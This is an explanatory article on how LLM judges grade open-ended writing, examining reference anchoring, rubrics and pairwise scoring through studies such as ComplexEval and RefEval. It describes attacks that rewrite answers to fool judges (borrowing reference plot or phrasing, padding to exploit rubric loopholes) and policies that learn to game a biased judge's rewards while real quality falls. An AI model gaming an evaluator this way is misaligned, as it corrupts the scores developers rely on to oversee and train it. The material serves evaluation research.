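# Judge designs for open-ended writing: no reference, several references, and rubrics

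## How a judge model grades open-ended writing and what a reference answer does to the grade

LLM-as-a-judge is the practice of having a large language model (LLM) grade text, usually written by another language model. The grading model, or judge, stands in for human raters, who are slow and expensive. Developers use judges to rank models and, in training, to pick out the better of a model's answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its name and reported that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

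Essays, stories and arguments are harder to grade than sums because they have no single right answer. Garcés Arias (2026) points out in *Reference-Based Analysis of Coherence and Diversity in Open-Ended Text Generation* that many continuations can suit one prompt, so a text's resemblance to a human one is separate from its quality. A judge model often receives a reference answer, a sample of good work meant to guide the grade, and may then mark down a good essay for differing from it. Reference anchoring is the tendency to score answers higher than their quality warrants because they resemble the reference.

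Four designs aim to reduce it. A judge can compare two answers with no reference, use several references that disagree with one another, or grade by a written list of qualities. It can also keep the single reference, with an added sentence saying that other good answers exist.

### What the judge receives and returns

In pointwise scoring, the judge receives a prompt and one answer, and returns a number. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical set-up, in which the judge's prompt contains a task description, the instruction with the answer to grade, an optional reference answer with its score, and a rubric describing each score from 1 to 5. The judge writes feedback and then an integer score.

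In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues point out that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, while pointwise scores can miss small differences and tend to shift more when the judge model changes. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) assigns pointwise scoring to tasks that need an absolute grade, such as giving feedback to students, and pairwise ranking to collecting preferences.

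Pairwise judging also introduces position bias, where the verdict can depend on which answer comes first. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict in only 65% of cases. They recommend running the judge in both orders and counting a win only if the same answer wins both times. Position bias varies widely among newer judges. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 of them and found that the first answer's win rate differed from an even split by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B.

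### Answer key, opponent or yardstick

A sample text in the judge's prompt can serve three purposes, and researchers use "reference" and "anchor" loosely for all of them.

A reference answer can serve as an answer key that shows the judge what a correct answer contains, which works well where correctness is the issue. On ten maths questions, each judged in both orders, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer 14 times out of 20 without a reference solution and 3 times with one. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to general instruction-following, with a prompt that discourages content going beyond the reference. That rule makes sense for padding, but it could also penalize an original argument that isn't in the reference.

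Even for factual questions, an answer key can be incomplete. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), grading by references alone judged 5 of 624 answers too leniently and 66 too strictly, mostly where the references were incomplete. A reference essay on a disputed question is almost inevitably incomplete.

When the sample answer serves as a fixed opponent, it is the text to beat. The benchmarks Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval compare every model with one chosen model, which avoids running all the pairs. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tried 22 opponents and measured how well each reproduced the ranking from all pairs. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the rank correlation was 0.96 for the mid-ranked Gemma 3 27B and 0.82 for o3, the strongest model in the set. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every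 rival, so those prompts gave no information about which rival was better. The choice of opponent therefore affects the ranking considerably, but the judge is not instructed to reward answers that resemble the opponent's.

A sample answer with a score attached shows the judge what a 3 or a 9 looks like. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, added one scored example to the prompt and raised accuracy by one to two percentage points. An example from an unrelated category of task helped as much as one from the same category, which suggests that the judge used the example's scale and not its content. The gain disappeared when they averaged eight scores per answer. Scored samples can also bias the judge. Li, Dou and colleagues attached scores to reference answers to the question being graded, and when the reference had a score of 1 to 4, three of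 their five judges tended to give that same score. The judges' scores matched human scores best when the reference had full marks.

A reference can serve as both a standard of quality and an answer key. *SurveyEval* (2025) gives the judge a human-written survey article on the same topic as the machine-written one, on the ground that scoring by rubric alone tends to be too lenient about rigour and evidence. The human article sets a standard, but a judge could also check the machine-written article against its contents. Reference anchoring comes from this second use, whether or not the designer intended it.

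### One essay question under the four designs

Suppose a prompt asks whether it is wrong to break a promise to someone who has died. The reference answer argues that it is, because the promise gave that person a claim and death does not cancel claims. The judge receives two equally good essays. One reaches the same conclusion as the reference by similar reasoning. The other disagrees, using an argument unlike anything in the reference. It argues that making a promise is reasonable only because the recipient can release the person who made it, so once nobody can grant a release, the promise no longer binds and only duties to the living remain.

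If the judge uses the reference as an answer key, the dissenting essay will lose marks for covering different ground, however well it is argued. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) describes a reference as a target for correctness, coverage and fidelity. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Curse of Knowledge*, use the term "solution fixation" for the error of penalising valid answers that differ from the reference. Attacks that exploited this error succeeded more than 45% of the time against one model, QwQ-32B.

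In pairwise comparison without references, the judge receives the question and both essays. The prompt doesn't favour a side, but the judge may still lean towards one. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges of factual answers often failed to follow a reference when it conflicted with what they had learned in training. If the same happens with philosophical positions, which the paper did not test, the judge's own opinion acts as a hidden reference that nobody can inspect or replace. Without a reference, the judge also has less help catching plain mistakes, such as an essay that misreports what Kant held.

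Divergent references are good answers that differ in position or argument, not just wording. The judge might grade an essay alongside one reference from each side. One reference would then share the essay's dissenting conclusion, but neither would make its argument about release. The references also have to differ in the respect that matters. *Same Output, Different Gold* (2026) scored one annotator's unchanged output on a multilingual benchmark against two sets of references and got 91.62 and 86.67. In Swedish the score hardly changed, which the paper attributes to both sets leaning the same way. That explanation is plausible, but the Swedish estimate is too imprecise to establish it. Two references that both condemn the broken promise would likewise function as a single reference.

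A rubric replaces the reference answer with criteria, and its effect on the grade depends on the kind of criteria. A content rubric lists points or conclusions that the answer must contain, for example "explains that death does not cancel the promisee's claim". It works like a reference answer in checklist form, so the dissenting essay fails it. A quality rubric grades features of the reasoning or writing regardless of the conclusion, for example "states the strongest objection to its own thesis and answers it", so both essays can pass it.

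Quality rubrics fail in other ways. Li, Wang and colleagues describe criteria loopholes, where judges overlook whatever the rubric leaves out. If the rubric omits originality, the dissenting essay may get no credit for its new argument. They also describe a halo effect, in which a judge gives similar marks on every criterion. *BiasScope* (2026) lists a tendency to check only whether the conclusion is correct and miss fallacies in the reasoning. A judge with that tendency would grade the conclusion even under a rubric designed to exclude it.

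The last design keeps the single reference and adds a non-exhaustive instruction, a sentence such as "this is one good answer, and others may take a different position". The instruction is easy to add, but it may have little effect because the reference is still in the prompt. It could also make the judge too lenient toward an essay that disagrees with the reference, so that the judge misses real errors the reference would have exposed.

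### The anchoring effect

To compare designs one needs a number for the harm. The anchoring effect is the score gap between agreeing and disagreeing answers with the reference shown, minus the same gap without it:

$$E = \left(S^{\text{ref}}_{\text{agree}} - S^{\text{ref}}_{\text{disagree}}\right) - \left(S^{\text{no ref}}_{\text{agree}} - S^{\text{no ref}}_{\text{disagree}}\right)$$

Each $S$ is a mean score over many answers of matched quality. With invented scores out of 10 for the promise essays:

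| | Agreeing essay | Dissenting essay | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reference | 7.5 | 7.0 | 0.5 |
| Reference shown | 8.5 | 6.0 | 2.5 |

The anchoring effect is the gap between the essays' scores with the reference minus the gap without it, or 2.5 − 0.5 = 2.0 points. The 2.5-point gap alone would overstate the effect, because the judge already preferred the agreeing essay by half a point for reasons unconnected with the reference. The dissenting essay's fall from 7.0 to 6.0 would also be misleading, because a reference can make a judge stricter with every essay. If the scores had become 6.5 for the agreeing essay and 6.0 for the dissenting one, the dissenting essay would have lost the same point, but the anchoring effect would be zero.

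*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) studies whether information about an earlier evaluation shifts a judge's score. Despite the similar name, this is different from the effect of a reference answer. It is anchoring as the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman used the term, a pull towards a number already seen, and comparing the same answer's scores with and without the number is enough to detect it.

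The formula works only if the two essays are equally good. If the reference helps the judge notice a flaw in the dissenting essay, some of the 2.0 points comes from better grading. One safeguard is to repeat the test with a reference that defends the other side. If the judge is pulled towards the reference, the essay that lost before should now benefit, but a real flaw should keep lowering the same essay's score. For pairwise verdicts, the equivalent measure is how much the agreeing essay's win rate rises when the reference is added.

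### Why agreement with human raters is a different measure

Few studies compute anything like this. Most report human agreement, which for pairwise judging is the share of pairs where the judge picks the answer that people picked, and for pointwise scoring is usually a correlation between the two sets of scores. Some of the raw share is luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

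Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Norman and colleagues found that a judge with "85% agreement" on the benchmark MT-Bench has a kappa of about 0.48. With two equally common labels, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. Ties, which their raw percentage leaves out, presumably explain part of the difference. They also found two judges that reproduced their own verdicts almost perfectly but had severe position bias, so consistency is not evidence that a judge is fair.

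A judge can agree well with people on average and still fail on unusual answers, because unusual answers are rare. In another invented example, the better answer argues something new in 50 of 1,000 pairs. Without a reference, the judge matches people on 80% of all pairs. With one, it matches them on 84% of the 950 ordinary pairs but only 30% of the 50 novel ones. Overall agreement rises from 80% to 81.3%, so researchers who report only the total will recommend the reference.

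Something similar happens in real data. Every judge in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* made the same choice as people when the answers were pooled, but judges sometimes chose differently from people within particular groups of answers. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026), a study of judges that assess the novelty of research ideas, concludes that validating a judge on human-written papers is weak evidence of how it will treat machine-generated ideas.

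Human raters may share the bias. In *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, Fomicheva and Specia (2016) had four groups of five people grade the same 100 machine translations from Chinese, each group with a different professional translation as its reference. The groups' average scores ranged from 1.98 to 2.74 out of 5. One clumsy but accurate sentence, "But all this is beyond the control of you", averaged 3.4 when graded against a reference with nearly the same wording and 2.0 against two freer ones.

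Each group had only five raters, so some of that spread could come from individual raters being harsher or more lenient. The researchers had also picked the sentences whose similarity to the four references varied most. Still, raters who shared a reference agreed with each other more than raters who did not (a weighted kappa of 0.37 against 0.33), which is harder to explain by severity alone. *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Ma, Graham and colleagues, 2017) reopened the question a year later, so the 2016 result is best treated as one study's finding. But if the people who supplied the human labels had seen a reference, a judge could score well on agreement by copying their bias.

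### From score to reward

In training, the judge's scores become rewards for the policy, the model that is learning. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, use a common method called GRPO. The policy writes several answers to one prompt, eight in their case, and the judge scores each. The training program then converts each score $r_i$ into an advantage:

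$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(\mathbf{r})}{\text{std}(\mathbf{r})}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. Pairwise verdicts can also be used for training once a rule converts them into numbers. A judge's agreement with a stronger "gold-standard" model on a fixed test set poorly predicted the results of training with that judge. After fine-tuning, judges that reason before scoring and judges that don't had similar agreement with the gold-standard model. But as policies trained with the non-reasoning judges earned higher and higher rewards from them, the gold-standard model's scores for those policies began to fall.

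Liu and colleagues did not test reference anchoring, but their formula shows why a small bias can matter. Suppose the policy writes four equally good essays on the promise question, three agreeing with the reference and one dissenting, and the judge gives 8, 8, 8 and 7. The advantages are about +0.58 for each agreeing essay and −1.73 for the dissenting one. If the judge gives 8, 8, 8 and 7.9, the advantages are the same, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap. Real groups also vary in quality, which dilutes the bias in any single group. But quality differences favour dissenting essays about as often as agreeing ones, while the bias always favours agreeing ones, so over thousands of updates the policy writes fewer dissenting essays.

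## ComplexEval: how far judges favour answers that resemble the reference

One way to look for reference anchoring is to rewrite an answer to resemble the reference, try to keep its quality the same, and see whether the judge's score goes up. Li, Wang and colleagues built the ComplexEval benchmark on this idea and tested six judges from 2024 and 2025. Three are ordinary models (GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3), and three are reasoning models (QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini), which work through a long chain of thought before they answer.

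### How ComplexEval alters the answers

ComplexEval-Basic contains 1,056 preference pairs, each with a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. They cover 12 kinds of task, including coding, translation and open question answering. The pairs came without references, so DeepSeek-V3 wrote one for each prompt. A language model drafted the rubrics.

GPT-4o-mini then rewrote the worse answer in each pair. To imitate the reference, it could use two or three of the reference's terms, copy its framing and borrow a transitional phrase, but it could not change the answer's facts or reasoning. To exploit the rubric, it added trivial facts, hedges and filler that matched the criteria, and kept the original errors. The judge scored the two answers separately, and a difference of half a point or less counted as a tie.

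ComplexEval-Advanced has 400 single answers in three harder areas: Olympiad mathematics, creative writing and role-play, where models act out a scene from a book. The references are official solutions, top-ranked stories and the book's own dialogue. To rewrite an answer, DeepSeek-R1 extracted one feature of the reference, such as its proof method or key plot events, and worked it into the answer.

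The attack succeeds on a story if altering it raises its score by at least 0.5, and on a dialogue if altering it raises its score by at least 10 points on a different scale. In mathematics, the attack succeeds if a judge that had correctly located the error in a solution no longer does.

### Five biases, and the size of solution fixation

Li and colleagues trace two biases directly to the reference. Format bias is a preference for answers that share the reference's surface features, such as its structure or stock phrases. Solution fixation is a penalty on valid answers that differ from the reference in substance, such as in method or plot. Another bias, stereotype amplification, arises when background material, such as a character profile, leads the judge to reward stereotyped behaviour that doesn't suit the scene.

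The other two biases come from rubrics: criteria loopholes and the halo effect, which Li and colleagues call criteria entanglement.

Solution fixation was strongest in creative writing. The table gives the share of stories whose score rose by at least 0.5. The "unaltered" column is the baseline and presumably reflects how much a judge's scores vary when it grades the same story twice.

| Judge | Unaltered | Reference's format borrowed | Reference's plot borrowed |
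|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

Borrowed plot events raised the rate by 15 to 45 percentage points over the baseline, while borrowed format raised it by only 4 to 14. With 20 stories from each of at least ten models, a rate near 0.45 has a margin of error of about seven points. That is far too small to explain the effect of plot, but it could explain the difference between QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 in the table.

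In mathematics, imitating the reference's format misled judges about as often as imitating its method. Judges missed an error they had previously found in 27% to 55% of cases when the solution imitated the format and in 36% to 48% when it imitated the method, against a baseline of 8% to 27%. Li and colleagues suggest that judges treat formulaic expressions such as "therefore" as signs of quality. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes a similar failure with proofs that had not been deliberately altered. Its grader gave too much credit to proofs that mirrored the rubric's structure, even when their central claims were false.

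Stereotype amplification was much weaker. Li and colleagues tested it only in role-play, where success rates were two to seven points above the baseline.

### Gains on ordinary pairs and losses on altered ones

Seeing the reference made every judge more accurate on the ordinary pairs, by 0.57 to 4.74 percentage points. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) also reports a benefit, finding that judges inflate exam scores and disagree more without the official answer and marking criteria. But on pairs where the worse answer imitated the reference, seeing the reference made judges less accurate.

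| Judge | Change on ordinary pairs | Change on altered pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | +4.74 | −1.66 | 6.40 |
| QwQ-32B | +4.00 | −1.15 | 5.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +0.57 | −4.50 | 5.07 |
| o4-mini | +2.75 | −1.00 | 3.75 |

The last column shows how much more the alteration reduced accuracy when the judge could see the reference than when it couldn't. The anchoring effect is calculated with the same subtraction, but using scores instead of accuracy.

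Whether to show the judge the reference depends on how many answers borrow from it. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, showing the reference would lower overall accuracy only if about three quarters of pairs were like the altered ones. With DeepSeek-R1, one pair in nine would be enough. Deliberate borrowing should be rare in an ordinary evaluation, because the models being evaluated never see the reference. In training, however, a policy could drift towards the same features because the judge rewards them.

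DeepSeek-V3 wrote the references and was also the judge that gained most from them, so part of its gain may reflect a bias towards its own way of answering. The losses would probably be smaller on a more typical mix of tasks, because Li and colleagues ran a pilot with 40 pairs per task and then drew most of the final pairs from the tasks where the alterations had shifted accuracy most. They drew only four pairs from each of the four least affected tasks.

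### Are reasoning models more affected?

Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more vulnerable. On altered pairs, references and rubrics lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy by an average of 3.35 points, compared with 1.27 for DeepSeek-V3. They suggest that a longer chain of reasoning gives the judge more opportunity to rely on the reference.

Their own data support this only in part. DeepSeek-V3 lost less than R1 on altered pairs but gained much more on ordinary ones, so the alteration changed the reference's usefulness more for V3 (6.40 points) than for R1 (5.07). In creative writing, borrowed plot raised QwQ-32B's success rate by 33 points, barely more than the 30 points for Qwen2.5-32B, its non-reasoning counterpart. The gap between R1 (45 points) and V3 (37) was also modest. The difference was large only in role-play, where the rate rose by 30 points for both reasoning models,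 13 for DeepSeek-V3, 7 for Qwen2.5-32B and not at all for GPT-4o-mini.

For biases that don't involve a reference, *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found the opposite. Judges with advanced reasoning, such as DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, were less susceptible to various biases than non-reasoning judges.

A possible explanation is that reasoning models are better at carrying out the comparison the prompt asks for. *Judging Against the Reference* replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and checked whether judges still graded by the reference, as instructed. On science questions with randomly swapped references, accuracy by that standard fell from 98.6% to 49.3% for Qwen-3-30B, but only from 99.0% to 85.2% for its "thinking" version and from 97.6% to 95.3% for GPT-5. Following the reference this closely is useful when the reference is an answer key, but it could make anchoring worse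 for a story or an essay on a disputed question.

### What rubrics miss and blur together

Rubrics helped most judges less than references did. On ordinary pairs, showing the rubric changed accuracy by −0.25 to +3.28 points. On pairs altered to exploit the rubric, it lowered the three reasoning judges' accuracy by 0.14 to 2.21 points.

Loophole attacks on creative writing succeeded 8 to 12 points more often than the baseline. In role-play they had almost no effect on the ordinary models, which Li and colleagues attribute to the role-play judge deducting marks for specific flaws, while the writing judge gives a holistic mark. Deducting marks did not protect the reasoning models, whose rates in role-play were still 12 to 15 points above the baseline. Real rubrics also have such gaps. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) inserted known errors into medical answers and found that rubric grading could miss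 clinically important ones, especially those the rubric's writers could not have anticipated.

The success rate of entanglement attacks in creative writing was 14 to 26 points above the baseline, but this figure is hard to interpret. In the role-play version, the rewriting model improved one quality of the dialogue by removing repetition and contradictions, and tried to leave the other qualities unchanged. If success depends on the total score, some of the increase was deserved because the dialogue had improved.

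*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured the halo effect more directly, in 12 judges scoring essays. It used the correlation that remains between scores on different criteria after accounting for the essay's overall quality. The average was 0.26, about the same as in the human raters with the strongest halo, but individual judges ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. These values depend heavily on calibration. The values for the same human raters ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 under one calibration and from 0.36 to 0.59 under another.

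Long rubrics caused another problem, which Li and colleagues call the attention limit. When a judge applied all the role-play criteria at once, it found no more than about 15 flaws, even in dialogues that had 20. Applying one criterion at a time removed this limit, but the judge then reported one or two flaws in dialogues that had none. Each extra criterion also required more computation.

### Did borrowing from the reference improve the answers?

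ComplexEval's results show bias only if the altered answers were no better than the originals, and there is reason to doubt that. Judges were less accurate on the pairs altered to imitate the reference even when the prompt didn't include it. QwQ-32B's accuracy fell from 68.6% to 62.1%, DeepSeek-R1's from 72.3% to 64.3%, and o4-mini's from 73.6% to 64.9%. These drops of 6.5 to 8.7 points are larger than the further 1.0 to 4.5 points that the same judges lost when they saw the reference.

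The rubric-based alterations make a useful comparison because they added mostly filler. Without the rubric in the prompt, the same three judges lost at most 2.3 points on them. Imitating the reference therefore made the weaker answers more appealing to judges, whether or not the judges could see it. The imitation may have made the answers better. Li and colleagues chose DeepSeek-V3 to write the references because the models behind the original answers were mostly small, and wording borrowed from a stronger model could well be clearer. ComplexEval still uses the original label for which answer is better, so a judge that chose an altered answer because it had become the better one would be marked wrong.

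The same doubt applies to the stories. In the paper's worked example, a nameless traveller takes shelter in a design studio, where the landlord offers him cryptic wisdom. The altered version names the landlord Thale and turns the traveller into a troubled woman with a blank journal, which she fills before she leaves. QwQ-32B raised its score from 5.19 to 6.81.

Li and colleagues argue that the additions are heavy-handed and spoil the story's ambiguity. That's a fair reading, but the new version also has a protagonist who wants something and acts on it, and many readers would prefer it. Li and colleagues attribute the increase to the rubric, which they say favours explicit emotional arcs and visible character growth. The example therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the reference.

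The "gold" stories add to the problem because they are model-written pieces that a panel of judge models had voted to the top of a ranking, so their plots probably contain things that judge models like anyway. The creative-writing test also has no condition without a reference. Its 0.44 against 0.07 for DeepSeek-V3 therefore corresponds only to the first half of the anchoring-effect formula, and the half that should be subtracted is missing. A better control would borrow plot events from another top-ranked story that the judge never sees. If scores rose just as much, the reference would not be the cause.

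In role-play, the judge's instructions partly explain why it favours answers that resemble the reference. One criterion requires it to deduct points when characters react differently than they do in the reference dialogue, so an answer that borrows events from the reference should score higher. The mathematics results are the strongest evidence of bias, because the rewriting model was instructed to preserve every error, so the altered solutions were as wrong as before unless it corrected some by accident.

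### From rewarding resemblance to penalising difference

If ComplexEval is right that judges give extra marks for resembling the reference, a bonus for one essay has the same effect as a penalty for its rival when scores are used only to rank answers or to compute advantages in training. ComplexEval doesn't show whether the bias extends to good answers that disagree with the reference. Its alterations always moved an answer towards the reference, and in the preference pairs they always started from the worse answer. An experiment could test this by taking a strong essay that agrees with the reference, rewriting it to defend the opposite view equally well, and comparing the two scores.

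In one of the paper's transcripts, a judge marks an answer down for differing from the reference. The scene is a confrontation between Katniss and President Snow from *The Hunger Games*. The judge rated Katniss's questions as a flaw of severity 4, the highest it gave in the scene, because she barely speaks in the original. Li and colleagues point out that the prompt had warned the judge about possible errors in the reference. But the role-play criteria also ask for fidelity to the original, so this isn't clear evidence that the judge penalised good work.

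Clearer cases come from factual questions. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of questions about Korean statutes, the judge tended to reject answers that gave more specific detail than a short official reference. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, tested the penalty on newer judges (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1). Each judge marked GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 physics questions without seeing a solution, with the correct solution, and with a deliberately corrupted solution, for example one with a flipped sign.

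Human markers had given full marks to 652 of the answers. On these, the judges' average error was about 4% to 12% of the available marks when they had no solution or the correct one, and 29% to 60% when they had the false one. The prompt told judges to credit a correct alternative method, but also to mark strictly against the solution. Correct solutions reduced the number of wrong answers that all five judges accepted from 13 to 2. The number of correct answers that all five rejected rose from 9 to 12, though an increase of three could be chance. Yeadon and colleagues suggest that judges may treat the solution as a stricter template and reject valid phrasings.

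These results show that judges from late 2025 still defer to a reference when grading physics, where a wrong reference contradicts facts they could check. They aren't a replication of ComplexEval, and nobody appears to have rerun its creative-writing test on 2026 models. ComplexEval's success rates may no longer hold, since judge biases have changed unevenly. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that position bias had almost disappeared from the five 2026 judges it tested, but all five still had a verbosity bias.

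Yeadon and colleagues also had the judges mark 275 short essays on topics such as the Kuhn–Popper debate. Giving the judges a guidance scheme with course content and possible ideas raised the average mark only from 52.4 to 53.6 out of 100, and did not bring their ranking of the essays closer to the human one. The human markers barely agreed on a ranking, with an average correlation of 0.05, so the experiment could not show whether the scheme made the judges treat unusual essays unfairly.

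## RefEval: what a judge loses when the reference is removed

Every ComplexEval judge was more accurate on ordinary pairs when it saw the reference. Shi and colleagues make the strongest case for giving judges references. They compared 11 judges with and without references, then trained models on the verdicts of judges that had them. References improved the results in both experiments. The first experiment measures agreement with humans and the second relies on another model's preferences, so neither shows how judges treat good answers that differ from the reference.

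### Eleven judges on 1,385 pairs

The pairs came from five datasets in which people marked the better of two answers. The judges were open-weight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and GPT-4o, a stronger model, wrote the references. Each judge evaluated every pair in both orders.

The judges agreed with people on 79.1% of pairs when given RefEval, a prompt that includes the reference, and on 73.7% when given Shi and colleagues' own reference-free prompt. The two prompts are otherwise almost identical, so the difference comes from the reference and the instructions for using it. The exact size of the difference is less certain, because the paper's figures for the individual judges average to 80.0% and 75.8%, a gain of 4.2 points instead of 5.4.

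References helped most on HREF, a set of instruction-following tasks (7.3 points), and on LLMBar-Adversarial (7.1 points), where the worse answer looks attractive but departs from the instruction. A judge given a plain, correct answer is presumably less likely to choose the attractive but wrong one. On MT-Bench, whose prompts include writing and role-play as well as maths and coding, RefEval's lead was 5.8 points. But another reference-free prompt, from HREF, scored 76.5% on MT-Bench against RefEval's 76.7%, so better wording alone could have produced nearly all of that gain.

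The selection of pairs also favours references. Shi and colleagues left out HREF's brainstorming and open-question categories, partly because they are more subjective. From InstruSum, a dataset of summaries written to specific instructions, they kept only the pairs on which all annotators agreed. These choices make sense for testing judges against a clear standard, but they remove many cases where people would disagree, as they might about two good essays on opposite sides of a question.

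References also made the judges agree with each other more often, on 81.4% of verdicts instead of 76.6%. Shi and colleagues interpret this as a reduction in variance, but agreement would also rise if all the judges favoured the same text. Human raters in Fomicheva and Specia's translation experiment similarly agreed more when they shared a reference.

### Four ways to use the reference

How much a reference helps depends on what the prompt asks the judge to do with it. LLMBar-Ref and HREF-Ref are prompts from earlier benchmarks, and Shi and colleagues wrote the other three. The last two columns give percentage agreement with people.

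| Prompt | Instruction about the reference | 11 open judges | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference-free | No reference shown | 73.7 | 86.8 |
| LLMBar-Ref | None | 74.0 | 86.3 |
| HREF-Ref | Consult it on compliance, natural language and accuracy | 74.8 | 84.8 |
| RefMatch | Pick the answer more similar to it | 77.7 | 84.6 |
| RefEval | Check facts against it and compare how closely each answer matches it | 79.1 | 87.6 |

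Giving the open judges a reference without instructions helped little. LLMBar-Ref scored only 1.7 points higher than the same benchmark's basic prompt with no reference. RefMatch scored much higher, although the judge only has to pick the answer that more closely resembles the reference. In these datasets, resemblance to a good answer was a better guide to quality than a weak judge's own assessment.

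RefMatch lowered GPT-4o's agreement with people by 2.2 points compared with the reference-free prompt. If matching the reference misleads a strong judge on instruction-following tasks, it should mislead the judge more on a disputed question, where a good answer may share very little with the reference.

RefEval is less crude, but it also rewards resemblance to the reference. Its rule against content beyond the reference would apply to the whole argument about release in the dissenting essay on promises, and in the pointwise version such content should lower the score.

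Shi and colleagues did not test RefEval with only that rule removed. In the nearest variant, RefEval-Rules, the judge is told to check whether an answer is about as effective as the reference, and the prompt discourages content beyond what the instruction calls for. The open judges scored 75.2% with it, about four points below RefEval. GPT-4o scored 87.1% with what appears to be the same variant, half a point below its RefEval score. The prompts differ in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that a strong judge scores only slightly lower when the prompt no longer calls for a close match.

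### Several references at once

The appendices also report tests with several references, written by five leading models of the time. In the voting version, the judge compared the two answers once for each reference, and the majority verdict counted. Average accuracy rose from 81.4% with one reference to 82.2% with three and 82.3% with five. Using five references instead of one raised accuracy by less than one point and took five times as many judge calls.

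Putting three references into one prompt did not help. On the four datasets in this test, judges scored 76.2% when they weighed similarity to all three references and 74.8% when they looked for the best match with any one. They scored 76.5% with a similar prompt that contained a single reference. The five models wrote their references as best attempts at the same instruction, so the references probably differed more in wording than in substance. The test therefore doesn't show how references that differ in substance would affect the judges' scores.

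### Smaller gains for stronger judges

The 11 judges vary widely around their average. The table gives each judge's agreement with people under the reference-free prompt and under RefEval, with GPT-4o added for comparison.

| Judge | Without a reference | With RefEval | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 61.2 | 69.6 | +8.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 63.7 | 73.2 | +9.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.8 | 79.4 | +7.6 |
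| Llama-3-8B | 72.3 | 77.5 | +5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.5 | 77.4 | +2.9 |
| GLM-4-9B | 77.3 | 79.5 | +2.2 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 80.1 | 84.9 | +4.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.8 | 85.7 | +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 83.3 | 82.4 | −0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.4 | 84.6 | +1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.6 | 85.9 | +0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.8 | 87.6 | +0.8 |

Most of the judges that did well without a reference gained about a point or less when given one. The margin of error for a single judge is nearly two points, so GPT-4o's gain could be chance. The pattern was the same in pointwise scoring, where references raised the open judges' accuracy from 67.8% to 73.6%, but the average for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only from 80.0% to 81.7%.

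GPT-4o was at a disadvantage in this test because it wrote its own references, which gave it no new information. Shi and colleagues therefore had an expert rewrite 23 of the references for LLMBar-Adversarial. GPT-4o's accuracy on that dataset was 85.4% without a reference, 86.8% with its own references and 88.4% after the rewriting. GPT-4.1 improved by a similar amount. However, all 23 references were for pairs that GPT-4o had misjudged, so the new versions could correct its mistakes but could hardly cause new ones.

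Weaker references helped less. As a judge, Llama-3.1-70B scored 83.2% without a reference, 83.4% with references from the much smaller Tulu-2-7B, and 85.6% with references from GPT-4o. Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller judge, was less sensitive to reference quality and gained about two points even with Tulu's references.

A small gain is easy to cancel. Suppose that a reference adds $g$ points of accuracy on ordinary pairs and costs $L$ points on pairs where the better answer is novel. The reference lowers overall accuracy once the share of novel pairs exceeds

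$$p = \frac{g}{g + L}$$

If $L$ is 50 points, as in the earlier invented example of 1,000 pairs, a gain of 5.4 points is cancelled once about 10% of pairs are novel, and a gain of 0.8 points once 1.6% are. Nobody has measured $L$ for essays, but a strong judge gains so little from a reference on ordinary tasks that even a modest $L$ could cancel the gain.

### Training on the judge's verdicts

Shi and colleagues next asked whether a better judge produces a better model. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of Qwen2.5-7B with only basic instruction training. DeepSeek-V3 wrote a reference answer to each of 60,000 instructions, for about $40 in total.

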